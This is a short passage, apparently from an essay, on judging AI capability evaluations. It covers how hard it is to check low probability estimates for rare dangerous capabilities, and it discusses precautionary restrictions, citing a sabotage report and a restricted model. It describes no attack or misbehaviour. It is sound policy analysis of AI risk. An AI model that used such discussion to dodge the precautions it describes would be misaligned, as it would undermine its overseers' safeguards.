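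The reply works only if the probabilities are about right, which is hard to check for rare events. If evaluators gave each of 20 models a 1% chance of having the capability and none had it, the result would fit their estimates, but it would also happen 12% of the time if the true chance were 10% for each model. Forecasts of trial results are a better way to find out whose judgment to trust, because researchers can check them within months.

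A company can also act as soon as it cannot rule a capability out, without waiting for a precise probability. Anthropic did this when it prepared its sabotage report, and OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra in August. This approach causes delay and expense for models that turn out to be harmless. If every new model scores too high on the tests to rule the capability out, the precautions will apply to all of them, and the company will need other evidence to decide when it can safely relax them.
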